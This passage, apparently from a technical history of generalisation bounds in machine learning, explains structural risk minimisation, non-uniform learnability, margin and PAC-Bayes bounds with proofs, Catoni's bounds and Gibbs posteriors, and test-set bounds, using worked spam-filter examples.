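Because the weights sum to at most 1, lowering the complexity term for some rules means raising it for others. In a class of 2^200 rules, at most 1,024 can have a weight of 2^(−10) or more, and so a complexity term as low as rule A's. With 1,000 examples, equal weights give every rule a term of 0.27, and no other weights can bring the term below 0.25 for even one rule in a thousand.

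The decrease for the favoured hypotheses can be much larger than the increase for the others, though, because the logarithm keeps that increase small, as in the earlier example of a thousand hypotheses with one favourite. Sterkenburg connects this with a principle of "luckiness" from earlier work on inference with short descriptions, by which a preference lowers the bound a lot if it suits the problem and raises it only a little if it doesn't. His example has 100 nested classes, with VC dimensions d from 1 to 100 and equal weights. Up to a constant factor, the complexity term is √( (d + ln 100 + ln(1/δ)) / n ), compared with √( (100 + ln(1/δ)) / n ) for a uniform bound on the largest class. With δ = 0.05, the term is 44% lower than the uniform one for a hypothesis from the class with d = 25, and 2% higher for a hypothesis that belongs only to the largest class.

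The term is lower for 95 of the 100 classes. This is consistent with the fixed total because the number of labellings grows so fast with the VC dimension that the last few classes usually contain almost all of them.

Sterkenburg also recognises that this reasoning is of limited help if the designer turned to structural risk minimisation because the uniform bound was too weak to be useful, since a slightly weaker bound in the unlucky case is not useful either. He discusses a 2022 paper by Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues that compared structural and empirical risk minimisation on one simple and one complex class. Structural risk minimisation had the better guarantee when the data came from the simple class, and empirical risk minimisation did when they came from the complex one.

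### Two networks with the same decision boundary

A neural network with 10,000 hidden units can contain a copy of a network with 10 hidden units, with the outgoing weights of the other 9,990 units set to zero. The two networks compute the same decision boundary, so they have the same training error and the same true error. Suppose that the small architecture has a VC dimension of 100 and the large one has a VC dimension of 1,000,000. With 100,000 training examples, the VC complexity term is 0.13 for the small architecture, while the bound for the large one is vacuous. Both are still bounds on generalisation, but they differ because each must hold, with high probability, for every network in its architecture at once.

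Both 16% and 100% can be correct upper limits on the same error rate, but structural risk minimisation removes the discrepancy by putting both architectures in one hierarchy, with a weight of 1/2 each. In Sterkenburg's formulation, a hypothesis gets the smallest complexity term of all the classes that contain it. The shared decision boundary belongs to the small class, so its term is 0.13 whichever network computes it. Covering both architectures adds less than 0.001 to the term.

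To use the smaller term, the learner has to establish that its large network computes something a small network could compute. This is obvious when 9,990 outgoing weights are exactly zero, but it can be very hard to establish when the large network merely behaves like a small one. In that case the smaller term still applies, but the learner can't compute it.

The same reasoning applies when the weights are assigned to parameter settings. Many settings of a large network compute the same function, and the weight of that function is the sum of theirs. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) study a learner that draws random networks until one fits the training data perfectly. Let p be the probability that a random network computes the same function as the teacher network that produced the labels. The learner needs at most about 1/p draws,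 so it behaves roughly as if its class had 1/p members, and the number of examples it needs grows with ln(1/p). They show that a disproportionately large share of a wide network's parameter settings compute functions that much narrower networks can compute. Weighting all settings equally therefore gives much more weight to these functions than to others.

### Non-uniform learnability

In 1988 Benedek and Itai introduced non-uniform learnability, whose name is easily confused with non-uniform bounds. Under Valiant's definition of learnability, one sample size must suffice for all problems in the class. Non-uniform learnability allows the sample size to depend on the hypothesis the learner has to match, but not on the distribution of examples. For example, matching the best straight line may take 1,000 examples, while matching the best polynomial of degree 50 may take a million.

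Benedek and Itai proved that a class is non-uniformly learnable if and only if it is the union of a sequence of classes that each have finite VC dimension. Structural risk minimisation proves one direction. For any h, the inequality true(ĥ) ≤ true(h) + 2C(h) shows that the learner comes within ε of h once n is large enough to make C(h) at most ε/2. For the other direction, we can group the hypotheses by the number of examples a successful learner needs to come within 1/8 of them with a failure probability of 1/8. Every hypothesis falls into some group. Each group has finite VC dimension, because otherwise it would shatter sets large enough for the university birthday argument to show that the learner fails.

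The class of polynomial classifiers is non-uniformly learnable but not learnable in Valiant's sense. Sterkenburg proves that empirical risk minimisation cannot learn this class, or any other class of infinite VC dimension, even non-uniformly. In his proof, he picks a hypothesis h and 2n points that the class shatters, then labels each point as h does with probability 2/3 and the opposite way otherwise. A learner that minimises training error reproduces the wrong labels in its sample. For every sufficiently large sample size n, its true error exceeds that of h by at least 1/48 with probability greater than 1/45, so no number of examples is enough for it to match h reliably.

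A non-uniform bound is an inequality whose complexity term depends on the hypothesis, whereas non-uniform learnability is a property of a class. The class of 2^200 rules, for example, is finite and therefore learnable in Valiant's sense, yet its Occam bound is non-uniform. Knowing that a class is non-uniformly learnable isn't enough to determine how many examples to collect, because the number depends on the unknown best hypothesis. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) compares non-uniform learnability with a third concept, in which the speed of learning may depend on the entire distribution. Neither concept includes the other, although the third looks like a further relaxation. Some classes can be learned exponentially fast on each distribution but aren't non-uniformly learnable.

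### Margins and hierarchies that depend on the data

The bounds described so far require the designer to fix the classes before seeing the sample. In 1998 Shawe-Taylor and colleagues extended structural risk minimisation to hierarchies that depend on the data. This framework includes bounds based on the margin, as Valle-Pérez and Louis explain.

The margin of a linear filter on a training email measures how far its weighted total lies on the correct side of zero. It is 3 for a spam email with a total of 3, and −1 for a legitimate email with a total of 1. Nobody can tell which filters have large margins on a sample without looking at it, so classes defined by margin can't be fixed in advance. For a chosen margin γ (gamma), the bound has the form

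true(w) ≤ train_γ(w) + c₁ ‖w‖ / (γ√n) + c₂ √( 2 ln(4/δ) / n )

for all weight vectors w at once, where c₁ and c₂ are constants and ‖w‖ is the length of the vector. The first term on the right, train_γ(w), is the share of training emails with a margin below γ. It counts errors as well as emails that the filter gets right only narrowly.

The number of measurements doesn't appear in the formula. With 10,000 emails, a margin of 1 and weights of length 5, the ratio ‖w‖/(γ√n) is 0.05 whether the filter uses nine measurements or 999. Shrinking the weights lowers this complexity term, although it doesn't change the VC bound. It also shrinks all the totals, so more emails fall short of the margin and train_γ(w) rises. The learner has to balance the lower complexity term against the higher training error. Support vector machines, a widely used method from the 1990s, do something close to this by looking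 for the linear boundary farthest from the nearest training examples. A weighted union bound over a list of possible margins also lets the learner choose γ after seeing the data.

### What justifies the weights

These bounds are useful only if the weights favour hypotheses that turn out to predict well, and learning theory provides no method for finding such weights. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue that it can't provide one. They base this on the No Free Lunch theorems, by which no learner does better than chance on average over all possible problems.

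Their version can be proved by counting alone. Suppose an unknown function assigns one of 19 values to each of the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and a learner has seen that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions agree with these observations. For any number the learner hasn't seen, such as 0, exactly one nineteenth of these functions give each possible value. So unless the learner prefers some functions to others, the observations give it no information about the values at unseen numbers.

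Most people would guess f(x) = x and predict 0, but x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, taken modulo 19, fits the three observations equally well and predicts 9. Restricting the choice to a small class doesn't determine which prediction to prefer. The straight lines a₁x + a₀ include the first function, and the cubics x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ include the second. Each class has 361 functions, so fixing either one beforehand gives the same complexity term. The second class looks contrived because Ebtekar and colleagues constructed it from the data, but the mathematics gives no reason to treat the first as the natural one.

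This symmetry is general. If we fix any rule f and reverse the output of every filter in a class on exactly the emails that f marks as spam, the class keeps the same VC dimension, even if the new filters are bizarre. Rademacher complexity has a corresponding property. Both quantities measure how much a class can fit, regardless of which functions it contains.

Past experience doesn't solve this in principle either. Learning from earlier problems which weights work well is itself a learning problem, with whole functions in place of single values, so the same counting argument applies. After any number of earlier problems, every function is still equally represented among the possibilities for the next one.

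The traditional answer is Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple hypotheses. The Occam bound doesn't prove that this advice is right, even though shorter codes give lower terms, because code length depends on the language. A rule that takes 10 bits in one language may take 200 in another, and the bound is valid for both. Sterkenburg reports a stronger objection by the philosopher John Norton, who argues that talk of simplicity only stands in for specific facts about the subject. On his view, ordering curves by degree works only when the processes that produce low-degree curves are more probable.

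Sterkenburg defends the razor without assuming that the world is simple. He treats the preference for simplicity as a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), he argued that anyone who wants the guarantees of empirical risk minimisation must choose a class of low VC dimension. In the 2026 paper, he argues that for richer classes, a learner can get a comparable guarantee only by dividing the class into simpler parts and accepting a worse fit in return for a simpler part.

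The luckiness argument explains why the strategy is clever, and the bound shows whether it worked. If the learner returns a hypothesis with low training error from an early class, the limit on its true error is tight and the preference has helped. If the training error is high, or the hypothesis comes from a late class with a large complexity term, the designer has reason to start again with a different hierarchy. This seems right, but it justifies only having some order of preference, not any particular one, as Sterkenburg accepts. He also concedes that he has no proof that every method with comparable guarantees must trade fit for simplicity, and names cross-validation, which tests hypotheses on held-out parts of the sample, as a possible exception.

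Ebtekar and colleagues propose a preference among computer programs that they call accessibility. They give each program a weight that halves with every additional bit, as in the Occam bound, but they measure its length on a computer with access to all the information the learner already has. On such a computer, a short program can output the text of *Hamlet* if the learner has a copy. They combine the predictions of all programs using these weights, and prove that another method can predict substantially better than this combination only if its code contains information about the data to be predicted that the learner doesn't have. The combination may still predict poorly, but no method available to the learner would have been much more accurate.

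No computer can carry out the method exactly, because it involves running every possible program. The theorem also applies only when performance is measured by the probabilities a method assigns to what happens, not by the number of mistakes, which is how the bounds in this section measure error. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a sequence of zeros and ones on which their method gets every prediction wrong, although the better of always guessing 0 and always guessing 1 would be right at least half the time.

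## 1997 to 2007: PAC-Bayes bounds

The Occam bound can't cover a spam filter with real-valued weights, because if the designer spreads the failure probability smoothly over all possible filters, each filter gets a share of zero. A small region of filters can still have a positive share, and the filters inside it give nearly the same answers. PAC-Bayes bounds therefore apply to the average error over a distribution of hypotheses instead of the error of one hypothesis.

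Shawe-Taylor and Williamson (1997), in *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator*, took the first step towards PAC-Bayes bounds. Their bound depends on the volume of a sphere that fits inside the version space, which is the set of weight vectors that make no training errors. A larger sphere gives a better guarantee. The physicist David MacKay had suspected a link between generalisation and Bayesian "evidence", the probability of the training data averaged over the prior. Shawe-Taylor, in *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, describes the 1997 result as the first formal version of that link. The 1997 bound still depended on the number of dimensions.

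David McAllester wanted to use prior knowledge as Bayesians do, but with a guarantee that holds even if that knowledge is wrong. *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1999; first presented in 1998) allowed any prior on any class of hypotheses, and McAllester offered the result as an alternative to the VC dimension. The learner could choose any set of hypotheses after seeing the data, but had to draw from that set in proportion to the prior. *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003; the journal version of a 1999 paper) removed this restriction and gave a guarantee that holds for every distribution over hypotheses at once.

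### The bound

The prior, π, is a distribution over hypotheses the designer fixes before seeing the sample. The posterior, ρ (rho), is any distribution the learner chooses afterwards. In Bayesian statistics the posterior follows from the prior and the data by Bayes' rule, but the theorem doesn't require this. *Grab bag* (2023), a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, notes that the prior and posterior may even be "totally unrelated".

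Let train(ρ) and true(ρ) be the averages of the training error and the true error over hypotheses drawn from ρ. The KL divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

KL(ρ‖π) = average of ln( ρ(h)/π(h) ) over hypotheses h drawn from ρ

For continuous weights, ρ(h) and π(h) are probability densities. The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same, and infinite if the posterior gives positive probability to a set of hypotheses with zero prior probability. If the learner restricts the prior to a set of hypotheses, the ratio ρ(h)/π(h) is constant on that set and the divergence is ln(1/π(set)). Restricting the prior to a set with a thousandth of its mass therefore gives a divergence of ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats.

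In its now common form, the PAC-Bayes bound guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over samples of n ≥ 8 examples, every posterior ρ satisfies

true(ρ) ≤ train(ρ) + √( ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / (2n) )

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, a posterior equal to the prior has a complexity term of 0.020, compared with 0.012 for a single hypothesis fixed in advance, because the PAC-Bayes bound has an extra ln(2√n). McAllester's version had ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2 in place of ln(2√n/δ), and 2n − 1 in place of 2n. These changes matter little once the KL divergence is large.

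### The proof

Let gap(h) stand for true(h) − train(h).

1. **One hypothesis.** For any hypothesis fixed in advance, large gaps are so rare that the average of e^(2n·gap(h)²) over all samples is at most 2√n. Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, which he first circulated in 2004, proved a slightly stronger fact that implies this. McAllester had derived a similar limit of 4n from Hoeffding's inequality, with 2n − 1 in the exponent.

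2. **Averaging over the prior.** Since the limit of 2√n holds for each hypothesis, it also holds for the average over hypotheses drawn from π. The order of the two averages doesn't matter, so we can take the average over the prior first. For each sample this gives a single number, A = E_π[ e^(2n·gap(h)²) ], and the average of A over samples is at most 2√n.

3. **Markov's inequality.** A non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample is therefore one for which A ≤ 2√n/δ.

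4. **Change of measure.** For any function f of the hypothesis and any posterior ρ,

E_π[ e^f ] ≥ E_ρ[ e^f × π/ρ ] = E_ρ[ e^(f − ln(ρ/π)) ] ≥ e^( E_ρ[f] − KL(ρ‖π) )

The first step rewrites an average over the prior as a reweighted average over the posterior, leaving out any hypotheses that the posterior never draws. The last step is Jensen's inequality, by which the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. Taking logarithms gives E_ρ[f] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π[e^f]. With f = 2n·gap(h)², and the limit on A from step 3, this becomes

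2n × E_ρ[ gap(h)² ] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)

5. **Taking the root.** The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so the left side is at least 2n(true(ρ) − train(ρ))². Dividing by 2n and taking the square root gives the bound.

The prior π has to be independent of the data because of step 2. If π depended on the sample, we could not swap the average over samples with the average over the prior, and the limit for fixed hypotheses would imply nothing about A. In the university birthday example with 10,000 training examples, if a designer put all of the prior's probability on the returned hypothesis after training, the KL divergence would be zero. The formula would then limit the true error to at most 2%, although the expected true error is at least 25%.

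The posterior, by contrast, enters only in step 4, after the one event that can fail. The sample is fixed by then, and the change-of-measure inequality holds for all distributions, so the learner can try a million posteriors on the same data and keep the one with the lowest bound without using up any more of δ. *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Alquier, 2024) describes the technique as a generalisation of the union bound to any set of hypotheses, including continuous ones.

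Maurer points out that Markov's inequality is the loosest step. He also shows that when each example is scored as right or wrong, the exponential average in his version of step 1 is at least √n, so a proof of this kind can't remove the ln √n term. Other proofs avoid the term but multiply the KL divergence by a constant above one, which gives a worse bound if the divergence grows faster than ln n.

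### Which predictor the bound covers

The average true(ρ) is the error rate of a stochastic predictor, which draws a new hypothesis from the posterior for every email it classifies. Such a spam filter can give different answers to the same email, which few people would want. The usual alternative is to let the hypotheses vote, weighted by the posterior. The vote can be wrong only when hypotheses with at least half of the total weight misclassify the email, so its error rate is at most twice that of the stochastic predictor.

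Seeger (2002), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, observes that averaging over the posterior often works better in practice than drawing from it, even though that factor of two makes the guarantee for averaging weaker. Both he and McAllester left finding a better bound for averaging as an open problem.

Another option is to draw one hypothesis and keep it. *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (Catoni, 2007) proved a bound for this case. It replaces the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) over ρ, with the value of ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) for the drawn hypothesis. The failure probability δ covers an unlucky draw as well as an unlucky sample. The bound holds for one learning procedure at a time, not for all posteriors at once.

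### Gaussian weights

Suppose the prior is a Gaussian centred on some weight vector w₀, with standard deviation σ in every direction, and the posterior is the same Gaussian moved to w. Drawing from the posterior amounts to adding random noise of size σ to each weight in w. The logarithm of the density ratio at a point v is (‖v − w₀‖² − ‖v − w‖²)/(2σ²). When v comes from the posterior, the first squared distance is on average ‖w − w₀‖² plus σ² for every weight, and the second is on average σ² for every weight. The noise cancels, which leaves

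KL = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2σ²)

With a distance ‖w − w₀‖ of 1 and σ = 0.1, the KL divergence is 50. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the complexity term is √((50 + 8.3)/20,000), or about 0.054. The formula doesn't include the number of weights, so a linear filter with 999 measurements, whose VC complexity term is 0.82, can have a PAC-Bayes term of 0.054 if its weights stay this close to w₀.

The learner can calculate how the term changes with the weights. Writing C for the complexity term, its gradient is

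∇C = (w − w₀) / (4nσ²C)

or about 0.046 × (w − w₀) in this example. Moving the weights a tenth of the way back towards w₀ lowers the term by about 0.0046, so the step lowers the bound if it raises the average training error by less than 0.46 percentage points. The VC term has no such gradient because it is constant over the class. The training error of a single filter is hard to optimise this way because it changes in jumps, but averaging over Gaussian noise makes it a smooth function of w, so a learner can lower the whole bound by gradient descent. McAllester, in *Generalization Theory*, a set of lecture slides, gives a version in which the penalty is proportional to ‖w‖². Its gradient shrinks all the weights by the same proportion at each step, as in the common training method called weight decay.

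### How much noise to add

A larger σ lowers the KL divergence, but the added noise usually raises the training error. We can calculate both effects for a linear filter. Suppose the filter has no offset, w₀ is zero, w has length 1, and each email's list of measurements is scaled to length 1. The noise then adds a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ to the weighted total. If w gives every training email a weighted total 0.2 on the correct side of zero, it makes no mistakes without noise, but its noisy copies make some. The table gives the results for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

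| Noise σ | KL divergence | Complexity term | Average training error | Limit on average true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 0.032 | 15.9% | 19.1% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.054 | 2.3% | 7.7% |
| 0.05 | 200 | 0.102 | below 0.01% | 10.2% |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 0.500 | 0% | 50.0% |

The limit is lowest, about 7.2%, when σ is roughly 0.085. Since σ is part of the prior, the designer has to fix it in advance or divide δ among several values of σ. With a linear filter, the learner can adjust the length of w instead of σ, because doubling every weight leaves the decisions unchanged but halves the noise relative to the weights.

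For a neural network, noise does more harm the faster the training error rises around w. The UBC slides note that if w lies in a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely affect the training error, the noisy network will still be good. McAllester's slides compare the noise to limited precision, as if the learner had specified each weight to only a few digits.

The posterior can also have less noise than the prior, but this is expensive with many weights. If its standard deviation is s instead of σ, Alquier gives the KL divergence as

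‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²) + (k/2) × ( s²/σ² − 1 + ln(σ²/s²) )

where k is the number of weights. Halving the noise adds 0.32 nats per weight. With 1,000 weights, that raises the divergence from 50 to 368 and the complexity term from 0.054 to 0.137. As s approaches zero, the divergence goes to infinity. This is the problem of the Occam bound again: a continuous prior gives no weight to a single, exactly specified filter.

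### A tighter bound for low error rates

The square-root bound has the same width for all error rates, although a low error rate fluctuates less from sample to sample than one near 50%. A hypothesis with a true error of 5% has a probability of only about 10^(−223) of classifying 10,000 examples all correctly. Hoeffding's inequality bounds this probability by at most 2 × 10^(−22), which is correct but far too loose.

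A more precise bound compares the two error rates through the KL divergence between two biased coins, often written with small letters:

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

Here q is the observed rate and p the true one. The small-kl bound guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

kl( train(ρ) ‖ true(ρ) ) ≤ ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

Seeger credits the first version, with ln((n + 1)/δ), to his 2001 work with John Langford. Maurer reduced the logarithm to its present form. The proof follows the same steps, with n·kl(train(h)‖true(h)) in place of 2n·gap(h)². Because kl(q‖p) is at least 2(p − q)², the small-kl bound implies the square-root bound.

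The upper bound on the true error is the largest p that satisfies the inequality. This p has no simple formula in general, but a computer can find it quickly with a one-dimensional search. The table uses the Gaussian example, with a KL divergence of 50 and 10,000 training examples.

| Average training error | Limit from the square-root bound | Limit from the small-kl bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.4% | 0.6% |
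| 1% | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 10.4% | 7.7% |
| 20% | 25.4% | 24.5% |

At zero training error, kl(0‖p) is −ln(1 − p), so the limit is 1 − e^(−0.00583), or about 0.006. Like the Occam bound for rules that make no training errors, this limit falls in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. The faster rate matters for neural networks because they often fit their training data perfectly.

Maurer notes that a learner can choose its posterior by minimising this bound. Seeger describes this minimisation as a trade-off between training error and the match between the learned classifier and the prior.

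### Catoni's linear bound and the Gibbs posterior

For a general class, the best posterior for the bounds above has no simple closed form. Olivier Catoni's bounds make the minimisation much easier by introducing a positive number λ (lambda). Alquier presents a version from 2003. For any λ fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

true(ρ) ≤ train(ρ) + λ/(8n) + ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ

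The proof has the same structure, but uses λ·gap(h) as the function f. For a single hypothesis h, the average of e^(λ·gap(h)) over samples is at most e^(λ²/(8n)). This bound is a step in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality.

With λ fixed, the learner can affect only train(ρ) and KL(ρ‖π)/λ. Minimising their sum is the same as minimising λ·train(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π). Let Z be the average of e^(−λ·train(h)) over the prior, and define a distribution

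G(h) = π(h) × e^(−λ·train(h)) / Z

Since ln G(h) = ln π(h) − λ·train(h) − ln Z, substituting into the definition of the KL divergence gives

λ·train(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π) = KL(ρ‖G) − ln Z

The last term doesn't depend on ρ. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the minimum is at ρ = G, which is called the Gibbs posterior.

The name comes from statistical mechanics, where distributions of this form describe particles at a fixed temperature, with energy in place of training error and λ as the inverse temperature. At λ = 0 the Gibbs posterior equals the prior. As λ increases, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest training error, and in a finite class its limit is empirical risk minimisation. Bayes' rule is the special case where λ = n and the error is the average negative log probability that a hypothesis assigns to the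 labels.

Of the earlier pair of rules, one has a 10-bit code and a training error of 12%, and the other has a 200-bit code and a training error of 5%. The short rule has 2^190 times as much prior weight, and the Gibbs posterior multiplies this ratio by e^(−0.07λ), so the long rule gets more posterior weight once λ exceeds about 1,880. With 1,000 examples, the values of λ that give the short and long rules their lowest limits are about 280 and 1,060. Both are below 1,880, so the short rule gets more weight. With 100,000 examples, they are about 2,800 and 10,600, both above 1,880, so the long rule gets more, in agreement with the Occam bound.

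McAllester proved that for a finite class, some Gibbs posterior also minimises his square-root bound. The right λ then depends on the KL divergence of the posterior itself, and there can be several local minima. But he found a much simpler posterior that does nearly as well, which is the prior restricted to hypotheses whose training errors lie in a narrow band. Under mild conditions, the lowest value of his bound is close to the minimum, over all training error levels t, of

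t + √( ln(1/p(t)) / (2n) )

where p(t) is the prior density of hypotheses with training error t. The best available guarantee thus depends on how much of the prior fits the data well, not on whether one exceptional hypothesis does.

It is hard to sample from the exact Gibbs posterior for a large network. Alquier describes a common substitute, which is to find the Gaussian posterior with the lowest bound. This posterior no longer minimises the bound over all posteriors, but the guarantee still applies to it because the bound holds for every posterior. Researchers later used essentially this method to train neural networks to lower their own bounds.

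### Paying for the choice of λ

If the KL divergence were known in advance, the best λ would be √(8n(KL + ln(1/δ))), and Catoni's complexity term would become √((KL + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). In the Gaussian example, this λ is about 2,060 and the term is 0.051, slightly below the 0.054 of the square-root bound. But the KL divergence depends on the posterior, which depends on the data. The learner can't pick λ after seeing the data, because each λ has its own exponential average and so its own set of samples on which the bound fails. A fixed-hypothesis bound doesn't cover a learned hypothesis for the same reason.

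If a designer guesses λ in advance, a close guess increases the complexity term only slightly. A guess of twice or half the ideal value raises the term by 25%, from 0.051 to 0.064. A guess ten times too large or too small makes it about five times as large.

The remedy is another union bound. The designer lists some values of λ beforehand and gives each a share of δ, and the learner may then use whichever gives the lowest limit. The powers of two from 1 to 8,192 make 14 values, so ln(1/δ) becomes ln(14/δ), an increase of 2.6 nats. At λ = 2,048, the complexity term is 0.053. Listing every whole number up to 10,000 would add 9.2 nats, with little benefit. Catoni uses an infinite list of powers with slowly shrinking weights.

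Alquier points out that the choice of λ can affect the predictor as well as the guarantee. If the bound is used only to certify a hypothesis found by empirical risk minimisation, a poor λ loosens the bound but doesn't change the hypothesis. With a Gibbs posterior, λ is part of the learning algorithm, so a poor value can produce a worse predictor.

Catoni's 2007 book also gives a sharper bound for low error rates. For a fixed λ, every posterior satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

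true(ρ) ≤ ( 1 − e^(−( λ·train(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) )/n) ) / ( 1 − e^(−λ/n) )

The right side depends on the posterior only through λ·train(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π), so the Gibbs posterior again minimises it. For posteriors with no training error, Catoni obtains the limit 1 − e^(−(KL + ln(1/δ))/n), which has no λ to choose. In the Gaussian example it is 0.0053, slightly tighter than the small-kl bound's 0.0058.

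### The best prior

Catoni shows that the average posterior is the prior that gives the lowest KL divergence on average over samples. The average posterior is the distribution of the hypothesis that the learner draws when both the sample and the draw are random. This agrees with the earlier result for single hypotheses, where the best weight for each was the probability that the learner returns it.

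With this ideal prior, the average KL divergence equals the mutual information between the sample and the drawn hypothesis. Any other prior adds a second term, the KL divergence between the average posterior and that prior. The designer can't compute the average posterior, because it depends on the unknown source of the data, so in practice the prior is a guess. The second term can then be much larger than the mutual information. Later researchers reduced this term by using some of the data to build the prior.

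### Occam, finite and VC bounds as special cases

If the prior is a list of weights on countably many hypotheses, the posterior may put all its probability on a single hypothesis h. The average errors are then just the errors of h, and the KL divergence is ln(1/π(h)). The PAC-Bayes bound becomes

true(h) ≤ train(h) + √( ( ln(1/π(h)) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / (2n) )

which is the Occam bound with an additional ln(2√n). For the two rules and 1,000 examples, the complexity terms are 0.084 and 0.270, where the Occam bound gives 0.070 and 0.266. The general theorem is slightly worse for single hypotheses because it also has to cover all the other posteriors.

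If the class has M hypotheses and the prior gives each a weight of 1/M, then ln(1/π(h)) = ln M, so the complexity term is the same for each individual hypothesis. Alquier recovers the finite-class bound exactly from Catoni's linear form by setting λ = √(8n ln(M/δ)), which is allowed because it depends only on M, the number of examples n, and δ. The complexity term is then √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)), as in the original union-bound argument.

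Even with equal weights, the PAC-Bayes bound is non-uniform for posteriors that cover more than one hypothesis. A posterior spread evenly over m of the M hypotheses has a KL divergence of ln(M/m). Suppose that 2^190 of the 2^200 rules have a training error of about 5%. With 1,000 examples, the complexity term for any one of them is 0.27. For a posterior spread evenly over all 2^190, the divergence is ln(2^10), or 6.9, and the term falls to 0.084. McAllester noted that when many hypotheses have similar training errors, as here, the new theorem gives a tighter bound than the Occam bound even for countable classes.

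Catoni uses the same idea to compare PAC-Bayes bounds with the VC dimension. The posterior is the prior π restricted to the group of hypotheses that give the same labels on the training sample as the one the learner selected. Its average training error therefore equals the selected hypothesis's training error, and its KL divergence from the prior is ln(1/π(group)). By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class with VC dimension d splits into at most (en/d)^d such groups on n training examples. If the selected group has at least an equal share of the prior, the divergence is at most d ln(en/d). For the filter with nine measurements and 10,000 emails, that is 79 nats, and the complexity term is at most 0.066, compared with 0.14 for the VC bound.

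A group with a larger share gets a lower term than this, and a group with a smaller share gets a higher one, with no upper limit. The VC bound protects against these unfavourable cases. Catoni also derives VC-type bounds within his framework. He adds an imaginary second sample, as in the original VC proof, and lets the prior depend on the emails of both samples together, but not on which sample each email came from.

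## 1998 to 2009: bounds for judging a model and bounds for choosing one

The designer of a spam filter can use a bound to plan how many emails to collect, to judge a finished filter, or to choose between filters, but no single kind of bound is best for all three.

Planning happens before there are any data, so the bound can depend only on what the designer already knows. The VC bound does, which is why we could use it to calculate the figure of 96,000 emails for a filter with nine measurements. A PAC-Bayes bound is less useful here, because nobody knows the KL divergence until the learner has chosen a posterior. Langford's thesis, *Quantitatively Tight Sample Complexity Bounds*, separates the planner's question, "When is learning possible?", from "Have we learned?", which arises after training and can be answered without assuming anything about the learning algorithm.

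Langford's blog post *The State of Tight Bounds* lists three purposes for bounds: judging how well a predictor will work, understanding what learning depends on, and designing algorithms. For judging, he recommends test-set bounds, which use labelled examples held out from training. Training-set bounds, such as VC and PAC-Bayes bounds, are computed from the training examples. Langford finds them less effective for judging but more helpful for understanding and design, where test-set bounds offer little.

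### The test-set bound

Suppose a trained filter makes 150 errors on 10,000 held-out emails, an error rate of 1.5%. The filter was fixed before anyone used these emails, so Hoeffding's inequality for a single hypothesis applies. With δ = 0.05, it adds 1.22 percentage points, giving an upper bound of 2.72% on the true error.

A computer can find a tighter limit from the exact probabilities. If the true error is p, the number of errors on the test set follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 10,000 flips of a biased coin. The limit is 1.72%, the largest p for which the probability of 150 or fewer errors is at least 5%. Hoeffding's inequality, like the square-root PAC-Bayes bound, is loose at low error rates. If the true error were at Hoeffding's limit of 2.72%, the chance of 150 or fewer errors would be below one in 100 trillion.

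*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) calls the exact version of the test-set bound "essentially, perfectly tight", because for any hypothesis whose true error is large enough, the bound fails on almost exactly a fraction δ of test sets. Langford wanted it to replace the common practice of reporting the test error plus or minus two standard deviations. If a filter makes no errors on ten test emails, that practice gives an interval of zero width, as if the filter were known to be perfect, while the test-set bound gives an upper limit of 26% on the filter's true error.

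The test-set bound still assumes that the test emails are drawn independently from the same source as the emails the filter will classify in use. A commenter on Langford's post gave the example of a prostate cancer detector validated only on men in the United States, or on several tissue samples from each patient. Langford agreed that this assumption is a serious limitation, and that it affects training-set bounds just as much.

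The filter must also be chosen without the test emails. If the designer tries 1,000 filters on them and keeps the best, each filter gets a thousandth of δ, and the limit for 150 errors rises only from 1.72% to 2.03%. But adjusting the weights to fit the test emails amounts to searching a far larger class. A linear filter with 999 weights and an offset, each stored as a 32-bit number, can take 2^32,000 forms. The complexity term for a finite class of this size is 1.05, so the bound is vacuous. Once the learner has trained on the test emails, they are training data, and only a training-set bound can cover the result.

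Holding out data also leaves less for training. Training on the 10,000 test emails as well might have produced a better filter, and Langford notes that for some learning problems the extra examples would reduce the true error from 50% to zero. He compared PAC-Bayes and test-set bounds for support vector machines on eight standard problems with 145 to 1,428 examples each, training on 70% of the examples and testing on the rest. The PAC-Bayes bound gave useful limits on the true error, but the test-set bound gave better ones, even when he used all the data for the PAC-Bayes bound.

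### Learners that compute their own bound

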